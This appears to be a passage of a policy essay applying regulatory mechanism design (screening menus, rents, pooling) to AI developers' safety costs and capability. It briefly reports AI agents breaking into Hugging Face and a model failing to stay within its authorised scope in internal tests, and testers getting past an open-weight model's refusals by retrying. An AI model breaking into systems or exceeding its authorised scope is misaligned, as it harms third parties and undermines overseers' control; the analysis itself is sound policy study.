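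American figures are weaker still. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* looks at California's privacy rules and a federal reporting rule, and calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author instead asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed. These estimates do not cover the state laws on frontier models. One of those laws, California's SB 53, spares smaller companies some of the burden because its stricter tier applies only above $500 million in annual revenue, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

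Fixed costs favour large developers, but they have a limited effect on the choice between a standard and a subsidy. Paying €360,000 for documentation doesn't change what a developer pays for its next test, though it does affect whether a small developer can afford to take part. Among the costs that do grow, external evaluations rise fourfold, so evaluating a more capable model properly may cost more.

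### Computing and delay

Safety research also uses computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab and assumes that it gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At least 73% of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. But Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, so we can learn little about safety from such a figure.

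In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing devoted to it. If a lab moves five percentage points of its total computing from capability research to safety, its capability research slows by about 5% when it started with half of the computing, and by 3.6% when it started with 70%. The same transfer therefore slows a lab less if it devotes more of its computing to capability research. But the transfer is still expensive for a large lab. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Five percent of that would be about $500 million a quarter, hundreds of times the compliance bill in the table.

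Delay became easier to observe in August and September 2026. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

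The lengths of these pauses are known, but their costs have not been published. One way to estimate those costs is by lost progress. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer that stopped all work for two weeks would lose about half a point, or about a fifth of GPT-5.5 Pro's 2.7-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. The actual pauses covered only part of each company's work and presumably set it back less. They also followed serious incidents, when carrying on would have been unusually risky, so they are weak evidence of what a routine delay would be worth to either company.

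Leading developers seem reluctant to promise further delays. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports an expert panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. This is expected if delay costs capable developers a lot. But it is weak evidence that these costs differ between developers, because a company that never made such a promise could not have weakened it.

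### When anyone can download the model

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can do much of its safety work after release. It can monitor use, ban customers, fix safeguards when people find flaws in them and, in the worst case, withdraw the model. AISI points out that an open-weight developer permanently loses all of these options once it publishes the weights. Users can also undo the training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by trying a few more times.

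The cheap classifiers described above therefore cannot prevent misuse of downloaded copies. The developer can still filter its training data and test thoroughly before release. After that, its main remaining option is to keep the weights private, at least for a while, which may mean giving up its business strategy. Its safety cost probably starts low and then rises very steeply. A small subsidy might pay only for better filtering. One large enough to keep the model private would be a different sort of policy, because it might have to compensate the developer for giving up that strategy.

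An open-weight developer does not pay to monitor copies on other people's machines, so its spending on safety may look small. But the relevant cost for the regulator is that of averting a given amount of harm, which is high when the cheap methods are no longer available.

The need for testing depends on more than capability. Open release raises it, because a test that finds a problem beforehand averts harm that nobody can reverse later. Open models may also be cheaper to misuse. AISI estimated that one long hacking run cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The British and American testing institutes later examined Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was well behind the leading American models on hacking, but its safeguards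 did not stop it from helping with attacks.

### Which way the two traits move together

Safety costs may rise with capability, since more capable developers may give up more when they delay releases or divert chips. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its computing has historically exceeded its supply, which gives this argument some support. Thorough evaluation may also take longer when a model can do more.

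Capability and safety cost may be negatively correlated because more capable developers have larger safety staffs and stronger models. Most of them also sell access to closed models, so they can use cheap monitoring that open-weight developers have given up.

These arguments concern different kinds of work, so both can be right. More capable developers probably have lower costs for monitoring and filtering, but higher costs for anything that delays a release or takes a large share of computing. The second kind of cost appears much larger, so among closed developers near the frontier, safety costs seem more likely to rise with capability. Including open-weight developers could remove or reverse this relationship, because many of them are less capable and face high costs for preventing misuse after release. A regulator might then have good reason to require a minimum period of testing before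 release while subsidising safeguards that developers run afterwards.

Comparing developers' safety grades with their capability ratings might show whether more capable developers face higher or lower safety costs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has reviewers grade companies on risk assessment, governance and similar criteria. The 2025 grades below come from its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The 2026 grades come from its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), as reported in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The capability ratings come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and are based on people's votes between models' answers.

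| Company | Capability rating, March 2026 | Safety score, December 2025 | Safety score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Google | 1,494 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 0.98 | ranked 5th or 6th of 9 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The rank correlation between capability and the newer safety scores is 0.6, or 0.9 without xAI. Six companies are far too few to establish a pattern. The scores are also based on public data and information the companies supply, so they partly reward disclosure.

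Even a perfect grade would measure how much safety work a company does, not what that work costs it. When each of the four developers expected to pay for half the harm it caused, costly-high did 1.5 units of safety work and cheap-low did 1. An observer who took more work as a sign of lower cost would have ranked those two in the wrong order. Capable developers may earn better grades because they have more to lose from an accident. Priorities clearly matter too. xAI's models rate about as highly as Google's, yet xAI's safety score is a third of Google's and fell by nearly half between the two editions. Its cost of safety work seems unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time.

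### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can measure the capability of released models fairly well. Epoch AI and AISI run their own tests, and CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Outsiders know less about unreleased models, which may need safety work the most.

Estimates of safety cost depend far more on what companies choose to disclose than estimates of capability do. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the data-filtering measurement, but only Anthropic can check the overhead of its classifiers on its own traffic. Outsiders can partly check a company's claims about what a delay would cost it against its investor filings, which also describe how it uses its computing power and what it expects to earn.

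A regulator is therefore likely to know more about need than about safety cost. This favours a subsidy graded by need over a graded standard, provided the regulator can count units of safety work.

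## What is the best scheme when capability and safety cost are both hidden?

A regulator that can see neither need nor safety cost can offer a menu that pairs different amounts of safety work with different payments, instead of setting one standard or one price. Garrett and Panova derived the best such menu for an electricity network, and their formulas can be applied to the four developers.

This example needs new numbers because the paper's model has a constant cost per unit of safety work and diminishing benefits. If a developer's safety work turns out to be needed, q units of it avert $20√q million of harm; otherwise, they avert none. Need, n, is now the chance that the work is needed, which is 0.6 for the two high-need developers and 0.2 for the two low-need ones. A unit of work costs $1 million at the cheap developers and $2 million at the costly ones, and all four types are equally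 common. The regulator's payoff is now the expected harm averted minus what it pays developers, so any profit it leaves them reduces its payoff.

The first-best amount q satisfies 10n/√q = c. It is 36 units for the cheap-high type, 9 for costly-high, 4 for cheap-low and 1 for costly-low. A regulator that knew every developer's type would pay each one exactly its cost and get an average payoff of 15.

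### When only safety cost is hidden

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a regulator that knows everything about a monopoly except its costs. The regulator sets prices and subsidies based on the costs the firm reports. It must not push the firm into a loss or give it a reason to misreport. The same reasoning applies if we replace the monopoly's output with safety work.

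When the regulator knows that a developer's need is high, the developer can only be cheap-high or costly-high. If the regulator offered the first-best amounts at cost, the menu would be 36 units for $36 million or 9 units for $18 million. Cheap-high would earn nothing from the larger option, but by posing as costly-high it could do 9 units for $9 million and keep the other $9 million. So the regulator has to leave it a profit of $9 million on the 36 units. This rent is the difference in unit cost multiplied by the amount of work asked of the costly developer.

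The regulator can therefore save money by asking costly-high for fewer units, because each unit it cuts lowers the rent paid to cheap-high by 1. The first cut does almost no damage, since the ninth unit at costly-high averts barely more harm than it costs, but each further cut does more. The best amount to ask for is 4 units. The fourth unit averts 3 in expected harm, enough to cover its cost of 2 and the rent of 1 that it adds at cheap-high. The average payoff from these two developers rises from 22.5 to 24.

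In general, if a share φ of developers is cheap, the costly developer's amount satisfies

n·S′(q) = c₂ + (c₂ − c₁)·φ/(1 − φ)

where c₁ is the low unit cost and c₂ the high one. If nine in ten developers were cheap, the regulator would ask costly-high for only about 0.3 units, because every unit there would raise the rent of nine other developers.

Cheap-high still does its first-best 36 units. Asking it for less would save no rent, because costly-high would lose money by imitating it. Costly-high would spend $72 million on those 36 units and receive $40 million.

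Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, show that the size of the cut depends on how much the regulator values the firm's profit. If the regulator values a dollar of profit at α dollars, the last term of the formula is multiplied by 1 − α. A regulator with α = 1/2 would ask costly-high for 5.76 units, and one with α = 1 would ask for all 9 and accept the rent. One reason they give for a low α is that many shareholders live outside the regulator's jurisdiction, which is true of the leading AI developers for most governments.

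Armstrong and Sappington show that a trade-off between fixed and unit costs can remove the rent. A developer may, for example, have low unit costs only because it keeps a large safety team. If cheap-high has to spend between $9 million and $36 million a year on its team, and costly-high spends nothing comparable, the regulator can reimburse both developers in full at the first-best amounts. Cheap-high would lose money by posing as costly-high, because it would get nothing for its team. Costly-high would lose money by posing as cheap-high, because it would be paid less than the $72 million that the 36 units would cost it. This works only if the regulator knows how the two costs are related and the team is an expense that the developer could otherwise avoid.

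### When need is hidden too

If the regulator knows each developer's need but not its cost, it applies the formula to the high-need and low-need pairs separately. In the high-need pair, costly-high does 4 units and cheap-high earns 4. In the low-need pair, both figures are 0.44. The average payoff is 13.33.

When need is also hidden, cheap-low will not accept 0.44, because it can report high need and high cost, do 4 units for $8 million and keep $4 million. Assigning work to costly-high now creates rent for two developers instead of one, so the regulator cuts that work further, to 2.25 units. The last unit must avert harm worth 4.

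The other three developers do their first-best amounts, including costly-low, which goes back up to 1 unit. The regulator previously held costly-low below that amount to limit cheap-low's rent. That no longer helps, because cheap-low now earns 2.25 due to its option of posing as costly-high, which is more than the 1 it could earn by posing as costly-low.

The best menu when cost and need are both hidden, with money in millions of dollars:

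| Option | Payment | Meant for | Profit for a cheap developer | Profit for a costly developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 units | 38.25 | Cheap-high | 2.25 | −33.75 |
| 4 units | 6.25 | Cheap-low | 2.25 | −1.75 |
| 2.25 units | 4.50 | Costly-high | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1 unit | 2.00 | Costly-low | 1.00 | 0 |

The average payoff is 12.75. Hidden cost lowers it by 1.67 from the first-best, and hidden need lowers it by another 0.58. A regulator that gave every developer the same contract would do much worse. The best single contract that all four would accept is 4 units for $8 million, which yields a payoff of 8.

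The regulator could also refuse to pay more than 1 per unit. The costly developers would then drop out, the cheap ones would do their first-best amounts without earning rent, and the payoff would be 10. Garrett and Panova note that this policy is never the best one in their model, because they assume that the first small amount of investment is extremely valuable at every firm. If a little safety work at a costly developer achieved nothing, letting that developer drop out might be sensible.

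The menu depends on good estimates of cost. Both costly developers would lose money on every option if their unit cost were 2.1 instead of 2, and if they were then free to refuse, the payoff would fall to 8.88. Guo and Shmaya study regulation when the regulator knows much less about the industry than the firm does. This probably describes AI better than a model in which the regulator knows every possible cost and how common each one is.

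### Telling apart developers with equal costs

As under the flat subsidy, cheap-high and cheap-low earn the same profit from any given option in the table. Cheap-high earns 2.25 whether it does 36 units, 4 units or 2.25 units, so the menu works only if it chooses 36 despite gaining nothing by it. Theorists usually assume that an indifferent developer chooses the option the regulator prefers, but a real developer that found the larger programme slightly annoying would choose a smaller one.

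Changing the quantities or the fixed payments doesn't help, because any change affects the two cheap developers equally. They differ only in how likely their work is to be needed, so the regulator has to make the payment depend on whether it was. For example, it could pay cheap-high's profit only if the work proves necessary and cheap-low's only if it doesn't:

- The 36-unit option pays its cost of 36, plus 3.75 if the work was needed. Cheap-high expects 0.6 × 3.75, or 2.25, while cheap-low would expect only 0.75.
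- The 4-unit option pays its cost of 4, plus 2.81 if the work was not needed. Cheap-low expects 0.8 × 2.81, or 2.25, while cheap-high would expect only 1.13.

Each low-cost developer now strictly prefers its own option to the other's, and neither can lose money. Very small bonuses of the same kind would separate the two high-cost developers.

Fixed payments have another limitation. Let a be the amount of work asked of costly-high and b the amount asked of cheap-low. With fixed payments, developers with equal costs must earn equal profits, so call the profit u at the cheap developers and v at the costly ones. A cheap developer could do costly-high's work and save 1 per unit, so u must be at least v + a. A costly developer could do cheap-low's work at an extra 1 per unit, so v must be at least u − b. Together these conditions mean that b is at least a. (With more than two values of each trait,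 the conditions are harder to state.)

So with fixed payments, the regulator can't get more work from costly-high than from cheap-low, however much it spends. But the first-best requires 9 units from costly-high and only 4 from cheap-low. The menu above avoids this problem because the regulator has already cut costly-high to 2.25 units to save rent. When low-need developers have even less need, the regulator can't avoid the problem.

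### Paying for work that isn't worth its cost

If the low need falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the first-best amounts become 1 unit for cheap-low and 0.25 for costly-low, while the amounts for the high-need developers stay at 36 and 9.

If the regulator kept costly-high at 2.25 units, cheap-low would again have to earn $2.25 million, so the regulator would pay it $3.25 million for its single unit of work. Costly-low could do that unit for $2 million and keep $1.25 million. To prevent this, the regulator could pay costly-low a rent for honesty or add more work to cheap-low's option. It would pay $1 million for each extra unit, which covers cheap-low's cost but only half of costly-low's, so the added work would make the option less attractive only to costly-low.

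With these numbers, the regulator does best by adding to cheap-low's work until costly-low has nothing to gain, and cutting costly-high's work a little further. Cheap-low and costly-high then share one option, 1.96 units of work for $3.92 million, which is an example of pooling. That amount of work is nearly twice cheap-low's first-best and about a fifth of costly-high's. The average payoff is 11.58, compared with a first-best of 13.88.

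Cheap-low's extra work is wasteful in itself, since it costs 0.96 and averts only 0.80 in expected harm. The regulator accepts the waste because it would otherwise have to pay more rent or get even less work from costly-high. Garrett and Panova prove that over-investment can persist even when the investment is almost certainly useless. If the low need in the example fell towards zero, cheap-low would still do about 1.44 units of work.

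A rule that makes a competent developer of weak models run tests that nobody expects to matter may still be well designed, because the regulator may have no other way to get some safety work out of a developer that needs it and finds it expensive. This justifies the rule only if the regulator can't tell the two developers apart, and a capability test might distinguish them for much less money.

The result also holds outside electricity networks. *Regulating a multi-attribute/multi-type Monopolist* (Szalay, 2009) studies a firm with two hidden traits, its production cost and the best quality it can achieve. The firm can choose to deliver less than its best quality. Under some conditions, the regulator does as well as if it could see the quality limit, because a firm that held back would only reduce its own rent. Under other conditions, high-quality firms would hold back unless the regulator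 let them sell more. The regulator then makes some of them price below cost, so that they sell more than is efficient, and even the high-quality firm with the highest costs can earn a rent.

### When every developer earns a rent

In the examples so far, costly developers only break even. This changes when costs are close together but needs are far apart. In the next example, the needs are still 0.6 and 0.1, but a unit of work costs 1 at the cheap developers and 1.2 at the costly ones.

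| Developer | First-best units | Units under the best menu | Expected rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap-high | 36 | 36 | 2.31 |
| Costly-high | 25 | 8.79 | 0.55 |
| Cheap-low | 1 | 3.01 | 1.85 |
| Costly-low | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.25 |

Three of the developers must earn rents because each could otherwise gain by posing as another, in a circle. Cheap-low could pose as costly-high and save 0.2 on each of 8.79 units, so it must earn at least 1.76. Costly-low could then pose as cheap-low. Its costs are nearly as low, so it would lose only 0.60 on the 3.01 units, and it must earn a rent too. Costly-high could pose as costly-low. The regulator makes this less profitable by paying costly-low's rent only when the work proves unnecessary, which costly-high expects 40% of the time and costly-low 90%, but costly-high must still earn 0.55. That rent makes posing as costly-high slightly more profitable, so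 cheap-low's rent rises to 1.85. Cheap-high must earn more than costly-high because it could do the same work at a lower cost.

In most screening models, the regulator could cut everyone's pay equally, without changing how they rank the options, until at least one type earned no rent. Garrett and Panova explain that their rule against losses prevents this. Every developer here just breaks even in one of the two outcomes, so such a cut would cause a loss whenever that outcome occurred.

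With these needs, all four developers earn a rent as long as the high unit cost is below about 1.28. Above that, the regulator chooses pooling instead, because adding work to cheap-low's option is an inexpensive enough way to keep costly-low from taking it.

Tying payments to later need also starts to improve the regulator's payoff here. In the two earlier examples, fixed payments could do just as well if developers broke ties in the regulator's favour. In this one, the best menu yields 13.92 with fixed payments and 14.09 with payments tied to later need. If the high unit cost is 1.05, the gap is much larger, 14.94 against 16.68. Fixed payments can't get more work from costly-high than from cheap-low, even when the two types' costs are almost the same.

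### When hidden need costs nothing

Garrett and Panova identify two situations in which the regulator loses nothing by not knowing need. One is when safety costs are public, because the regulator can then ask each developer its need, require the matching first-best amount and reimburse the cost exactly. Cheap-high would earn zero from either 36 units or 4, so it has no reason to lie. In the original example, the payoff returns to 15.

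When both traits are hidden, the regulator gains more from learning developers' costs than from learning their needs. Learning every developer's need raises the payoff from 12.75 to 13.33, while learning every developer's cost raises it to 15, a gain nearly four times as large. But safety cost is also harder for outsiders to observe. The subsidy graded by known need reached the first-best without information about cost, but only because payments in that example were free. Here the profits it left with developers would count as a loss.

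The other situation is when the regulator can impose large enough penalties. It can then attach a bet to each report of need. In the example with needs of 0.6 and 0.2 and costs of 1 and 2, the regulator starts from the menu it would use if it knew need. A developer that chooses either high-need option receives an extra $3.56 million if the work proves necessary and pays $5.33 million if it doesn't. On average, a developer with a need of 0.6 breaks even on this bet, and one with a need of 0.2 loses $3.56 million, which is exactly what cheap-low would have gained by lying. So everyone reports need truthfully, and the payoff rises to 13.33, the same as if need were known.

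The regulator learns nothing about safety cost from the bet, because whether the work proves necessary is unrelated to what it cost. An audit that gave even an imprecise signal of a developer's costs could do for cost what the bet does for need. *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (1988) derives the conditions under which a public signal correlated with a seller's costs makes the seller's private information harmless to the buyer. Armstrong and Sappington add that when penalties are capped at a low enough level, the firm keeps some rent and the regulator again distorts the firm's choices.

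An honest developer can lose the bet. Costly-high spends $8 million on its 4 units, and four times in ten it forfeits $5.33 million because the work turns out not to have been needed. Garrett and Panova's rule against losses therefore excludes the bet. A leading AI developer could easily absorb such a loss, but a start-up might not be able to. Because the penalty is for a poor forecast, it can be far smaller than the damages a court might award after a disaster, so a developer could afford the penalty even if it couldn't afford those damages.

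### Would the scheme work for AI developers?

Unlike the electricity network, an AI developer with high need probably also earns more. Revenue that the developer earns whichever option it chooses does not affect its choice, but revenue it loses to safety work, for instance through a delayed release, is part of its safety cost. So if capable developers lose more from delay, need and safety cost are correlated, whereas Garrett and Panova assume that they are not.

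Some effects of capability fit neither description. A developer that officially reports high need might attract customers who want a powerful model, or alarm its investors. Even a regulator that knows the developer's safety cost might then not get honest reports for free. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988), which studies a trait that affects the firm's revenue, finds that hidden demand is harmless when each extra unit costs more to produce than the last. When each extra unit costs less, the regulator cannot use the firm's knowledge of demand and sets one price regardless.

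**Need must become observable.** It is harder to see whether a safeguard was needed than whether a power line carries electricity, because when a safeguard works, the harm it prevented never happens. A year without harm may mean that the safeguards were good or that the model was harmless. The regulator would probably have to use a substitute for direct observation, such as an independent test of the model's dangerous abilities some months after release.

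Developers could manipulate that test. If cheap-high chose the 4-unit option and deliberately made its model fail, it would be certain to collect the $2.81 million bonus for unneeded work, which is more than the $2.25 million it expects from being honest. The regulator should therefore avoid rewarding a developer for appearing harmless. It could pay cheap-low its $2.25 million unconditionally. It could pay cheap-high slightly more than that on average, but only if its model demonstrates the abilities the developer reported, which cheap-low cannot fake.

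If nobody can measure need at individual developers, the regulator might use results for the whole industry. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) design payments that depend on how far a firm's action differs from the market average and on a publicly observed aggregate outcome. Firms do not have to disclose what they know. But an industry-wide outcome can't show which of two developers had the greater need, so it is a poor substitute for the bet described above.

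**Payments must be possible.** An AI regulator may have no budget for paying developers, but it may be able to charge them. Subtracting the same amount from every payment keeps the differences between options the same, so developers would choose as before, provided they could not leave and could afford the charge. If the regulator subtracts $38.25 million from each payment in the first menu, a developer can do 36 units and pay nothing, do 4 units and pay $32 million, do 2.25 units and pay $33.75 million, or do 1 unit and pay $36.25 million. Costly-low would pay a great deal for being harmless and inefficient, which would be hard to defend politically.

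If the regulator and the developer cannot pay each other, a developer that bears its own costs will choose the option with the least work unless the regulator can offer something else, such as faster approval. Amador and Bagwell study Baron and Myerson's problem under this restriction in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*. They find conditions under which the best policy is a cap on the firm's price, and show that the best cap can be so low that high-cost firms shut down. The counterpart for AI would be a minimum amount of safety work that some developers could not afford.

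**The regulator must keep its promises.** Once developers have chosen from the menu, the regulator could take back the cheap developers' profits of 2.25 in the next round. Armstrong and Sappington point out that political pressure may also make it hard to keep knowingly paying a firm more than its costs. A cheap developer that expects to lose its profits will pose as a costly one from the start.

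Renegotiation can cause trouble even when both sides want it. Costly-high does 2.25 units when 9 would be better, so once the regulator has identified it, they could agree to raise the amount. But if cheap developers foresee that agreement, posing as costly-high becomes worth 9 in the next round instead of 2.25. Armstrong and Sappington show that when the future matters enough, a regulator that can't resist renegotiating may do better to give every firm the same contract at first, so it doesn't learn their types too early. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator would face this temptation often, though what it learned about need would also go out of date quickly.

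The best menu depends on how the two traits are related. Take an example where developers' needs are 0.6 or 0.2 and their costs are 1 or 2. If every high-need developer is costly and every low-need one is cheap, the best menu is a single contract of 4 units for $8 million, which yields 8, compared with a first-best of 11. If every high-need developer is cheap and every low-need one is costly, the best menu yields 18.67, compared with a first-best of 19. The evidence on closed developers near the frontier is weak, but it points towards the first case, in which a menu would achieve little that a uniform requirement could not.

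## What does truthful self-selection require when developers differ in several ways?

The menu for the four developers had only four options, but finding it required working out which developers would want to imitate which others. A real regulator would face many more types of developer and more than one kind of safety work. It would need a way to identify menus from which developers will choose honestly, without testing every possible lie.

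### Why one trait is easy

Suppose developers differ only in what a unit of safety work costs them, and this cost can take ten values. Each type could imitate nine others, which makes 90 possible misreports. Rochet and Stole's survey, *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, explains why the regulator needs to check only nine of these if the menu asks for less work from developers with higher costs. The regulator just has to make sure that no type prefers the option meant for the next costlier type.

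To see why, suppose three developers have unit costs of 1, 2 and 3. If the cost-2 developer prefers its own option to the cost-3 option, then its own option pays enough more to cover the extra units it requires. Those units cost the cost-1 developer even less, so it also prefers the cost-2 option to the cost-3 option. If it prefers its own option to the cost-2 option, then it also prefers its own option to the cost-3 option. This reasoning relies on an assumption economists call *single crossing*, which means that one developer can do extra work at a lower cost than another, however much work they are already doing.

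Now suppose there are two kinds of safety work, testing and security, and some developers are good at testing but bad at security, while others are the reverse. No single ranking of developers then holds for both kinds of work. The problem is the lack of an order in which each step makes all extra work cheaper. Rochet and Stole stress that the number of traits is not itself the problem, since anyone can number a list of types from 1 upwards.

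The lack of a single ranking of developers by cost can even help the regulator. Suppose one developer pays 1 per unit for testing and 3 for security, while another pays 3 for testing and 1 for security. The regulator wants each developer to provide 9 units of the measure it can do more cheaply and 1 unit of the other measure. Each developer's package costs it 12 but would cost the other developer 28. The regulator can therefore pay each developer exactly 12, and neither will pretend to be the other.

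### A loop of three developers

In harder cases, the regulator can check every pair of developers and find no problem, even though the menu cannot work. Suppose developer A pays $2 million per unit for testing and the same for security. Developer B pays $3 million for testing and $2 million for security, while developer C pays $2 million for testing and $3 million for security. The regulator intends one package for each developer.

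The cost of each package to each developer, in millions of dollars:

| Package | Meant for | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 testing, 5 security | A | 26 | 34 | 31 |
| 6 testing, 9 security | B | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| 2 testing, 4 security | C | 12 | 14 | 16 |

A can do B's package for 6 less than B can, so A must earn at least 6 more than B or it will pose as B. B would have to spend 8 more than A to do A's package, so A can earn at most 8 more than B, or B will pose as A. By the same reasoning, B must earn between 2 and 3 more than C, and A must earn between 4 and 5 more than C.

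Payments can satisfy each of these ranges separately, but not all of them together. If A earns at least 6 more than B, and B earns at least 2 more than C, then A earns at least 8 more than C. But C would take A's package if that gap were more than 5, so no set of payments makes all three developers honest.

The general condition is *cyclical monotonicity*, which applies to closed loops of types. Each step in a loop has a value, which is how much less the next type's package would cost the current type than it costs the next type. The value is negative if the package would cost the current type more. Rochet proved in 1987 that payments can make every developer choose the package meant for its type if and only if no loop's values add up to more than zero. Here the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 6 + 2 − 5 = 3, so no such payments exist. With four types there are 20 loops to check,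 counting pairs and both directions of travel. With one trait and single crossing, no loop has a total above zero once the amounts are in the right order.

The regulator can fix the menu by raising A's security work from 5 units to 8, which makes A's package less attractive to C, or by cutting B's testing from 6 units to 3. After the first fix, the lowest profits at which no developer gains by posing as another are 0 for C, 2 for B and 8 for A. B must earn 2 because it could earn that much by posing as C. A must earn 8 because, by posing as B, it could earn B's profit of 2 plus another 6.

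These profits depend on which types exist, not on how common they are. Without C, the regulator could leave B with no profit and A with a profit of 6. A package written for one unusual start-up can therefore raise what the regulator pays companies that would never be mistaken for it.

The repaired menu also shows why the calculations get difficult. Each unit of testing that the regulator removes from B's package lowers A's profit by 1, until B does only 2 units. A then finds C's package as tempting as B's, so cutting B's testing further saves the regulator nothing. When only one safety cost was hidden, the regulator could add a known charge for rent to the cost of the developer with the higher safety cost, then choose the amount of work. With several traits, that charge depends on the menu the regulator is still designing.

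### Profit as a curved surface

When traits can take any value in a range, checking loops becomes impractical, but there is a neater description for developers whose profit is linear in their traits. Need and safety cost fit this pattern. Suppose each option has an amount of work q, a fixed payment t and a bonus B that the regulator pays only if the work proves necessary. A developer with need n and unit cost c expects a profit of

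t + n·B − c·q

Let U(n, c) be the profit a developer gets from its favourite option. Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, build on Rochet's finding that a profit function can come from some menu exactly when it is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, and its slopes match the options developers choose. In this case the slopes are

∂U/∂n = B and ∂U/∂c = −q

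The profit from any single option is a plane when plotted against n and c. Each developer picks the option whose plane is highest at its own position, so the profits developers earn form the upper surface of these planes, which is always convex. The surface has the same slope as the plane it touches, which gives the two equations. Conversely, given any convex surface, the regulator can offer each type the plane that just touches the surface at that type's position. The other planes lie on or below the surface there, so no developer gains by choosing one of them.

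The regulator can therefore design one surface instead of a long list of contracts, but it can't choose the work and the bonuses separately. Wherever the surface is smooth, its slopes must be consistent with each other:

∂B/∂c = −∂q/∂n

If developers with greater need are to do more work, developers with lower costs must get larger bonuses, and bonuses must rise as costs fall at exactly the rate that work rises with need. Without bonuses, work cannot rise with need, except where indifferent developers break ties in the regulator's favour, as in the earlier menu.

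The first-best itself passes the test. In the earlier example, q units of work averted $20√q million of harm if they were needed. Suppose the regulator pays a developer that full amount whenever its work proves necessary. Every developer then does the right amount, and its profit is 100n²/c, which is a convex function. But this leaves $36 million with cheap-high and $2 million with costly-low, which is the whole social gain. Honesty is compatible with the right amount of work here, and the difficulty is the expense. (When one developer's information also matters to others, honesty can itself rule out the first-best, a problem that belongs with competition.)

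The description assumes that developers care only about their average profit, so it does not fit a start-up that could go bankrupt if it missed a bonus. Rochet and Choné note that there is no such simple characterisation without linearity.

### Why different developers end up with the same package

Rochet and Choné studied a monopolist selling goods with several qualities to buyers who value each quality differently. They say the same method works for a regulated firm that must weigh its customers' interests against its profit. They found that pooling is typical when buyers differ in several traits, even if types follow a very regular distribution, whereas reasonable assumptions about the distribution rule out pooling when buyers differ in only one.

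Taking all the profit from some types conflicts with keeping the profit function convex. Suppose three developers have unit costs for testing and security of (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 2). Any package costs the third developer the average of what it costs the other two, so a package that pays more than the third developer's cost also pays more than the cost of at least one of the others. A regulator that wants to leave the first two with no profit therefore cannot leave any for the third. It has to compromise, and the best compromise often gives neighbouring types the same package.

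Earlier authors had found solutions with no such pooling, but Rochet and Choné show that these solutions are fragile. In one, an arbitrarily small shift in the range of types restores pooling. In Rochet and Choné's own examples, buyers with high demand get products tailored to them, while those with lower demand have less choice. In one example, the low-demand buyers who buy anything must take equal quantities of two goods.

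Applied to AI, this suggests that a regulator would design individual programmes for developers that are good at both testing and security, and offer many of the others a short list of standard packages. Packages with more testing would also require more security, even for a developer that would rather do only one. Such a tiered rule can be close to the best available even if it looks crude.

*When Is Multidimensional Screening a Convex Program?* (Figalli, Kim and McCann, 2010) describes the robustness of pooling as an open question, because the known proofs depend on particular forms of payoff. But some pooling is unavoidable when the regulator has fewer instruments than developers have hidden traits.

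### Leaving some developers out

The economist Mark Armstrong showed in 1996 that a seller whose buyers differ in several hidden traits often does best by setting prices that some buyers refuse. Rochet and Stole explain this by comparing two effects of a small price rise. The gain from the remaining buyers is proportional to the rise, but the number of buyers lost is proportional to the square of the rise, because few buyers place a low value on everything.

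The same comparison works for payments to developers. Suppose the regulator buys a package of one unit of testing and one of security, worth $7 million to the public. Each unit costs a developer between $1 million and $2 million, with all values equally likely and the two costs unrelated. Paying $4 million attracts every developer. Paying $0.1 million less loses only the 0.5% that are very expensive at both. The regulator does best to pay about $3.71 million, which loses 4.2% of developers. If the package's total cost were instead a single trait, equally likely to take any value between $2 million and $4 million, a $0.1 million cut would lose 5% of developers, and the regulator would do best to pay $4 million.

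The optimal amount of exclusion can be very small. If the package were worth $20 million, the regulator would exclude only 0.2% of developers. Rochet and Stole also point out that the exclusion result comes from the thin corner of the distribution, not from having several traits as such. In their two-trait example without that corner, exclusion can disappear. Figalli and colleagues extend Armstrong's result to a much wider class of models, but find it less general when the numbers of traits and instruments differ.

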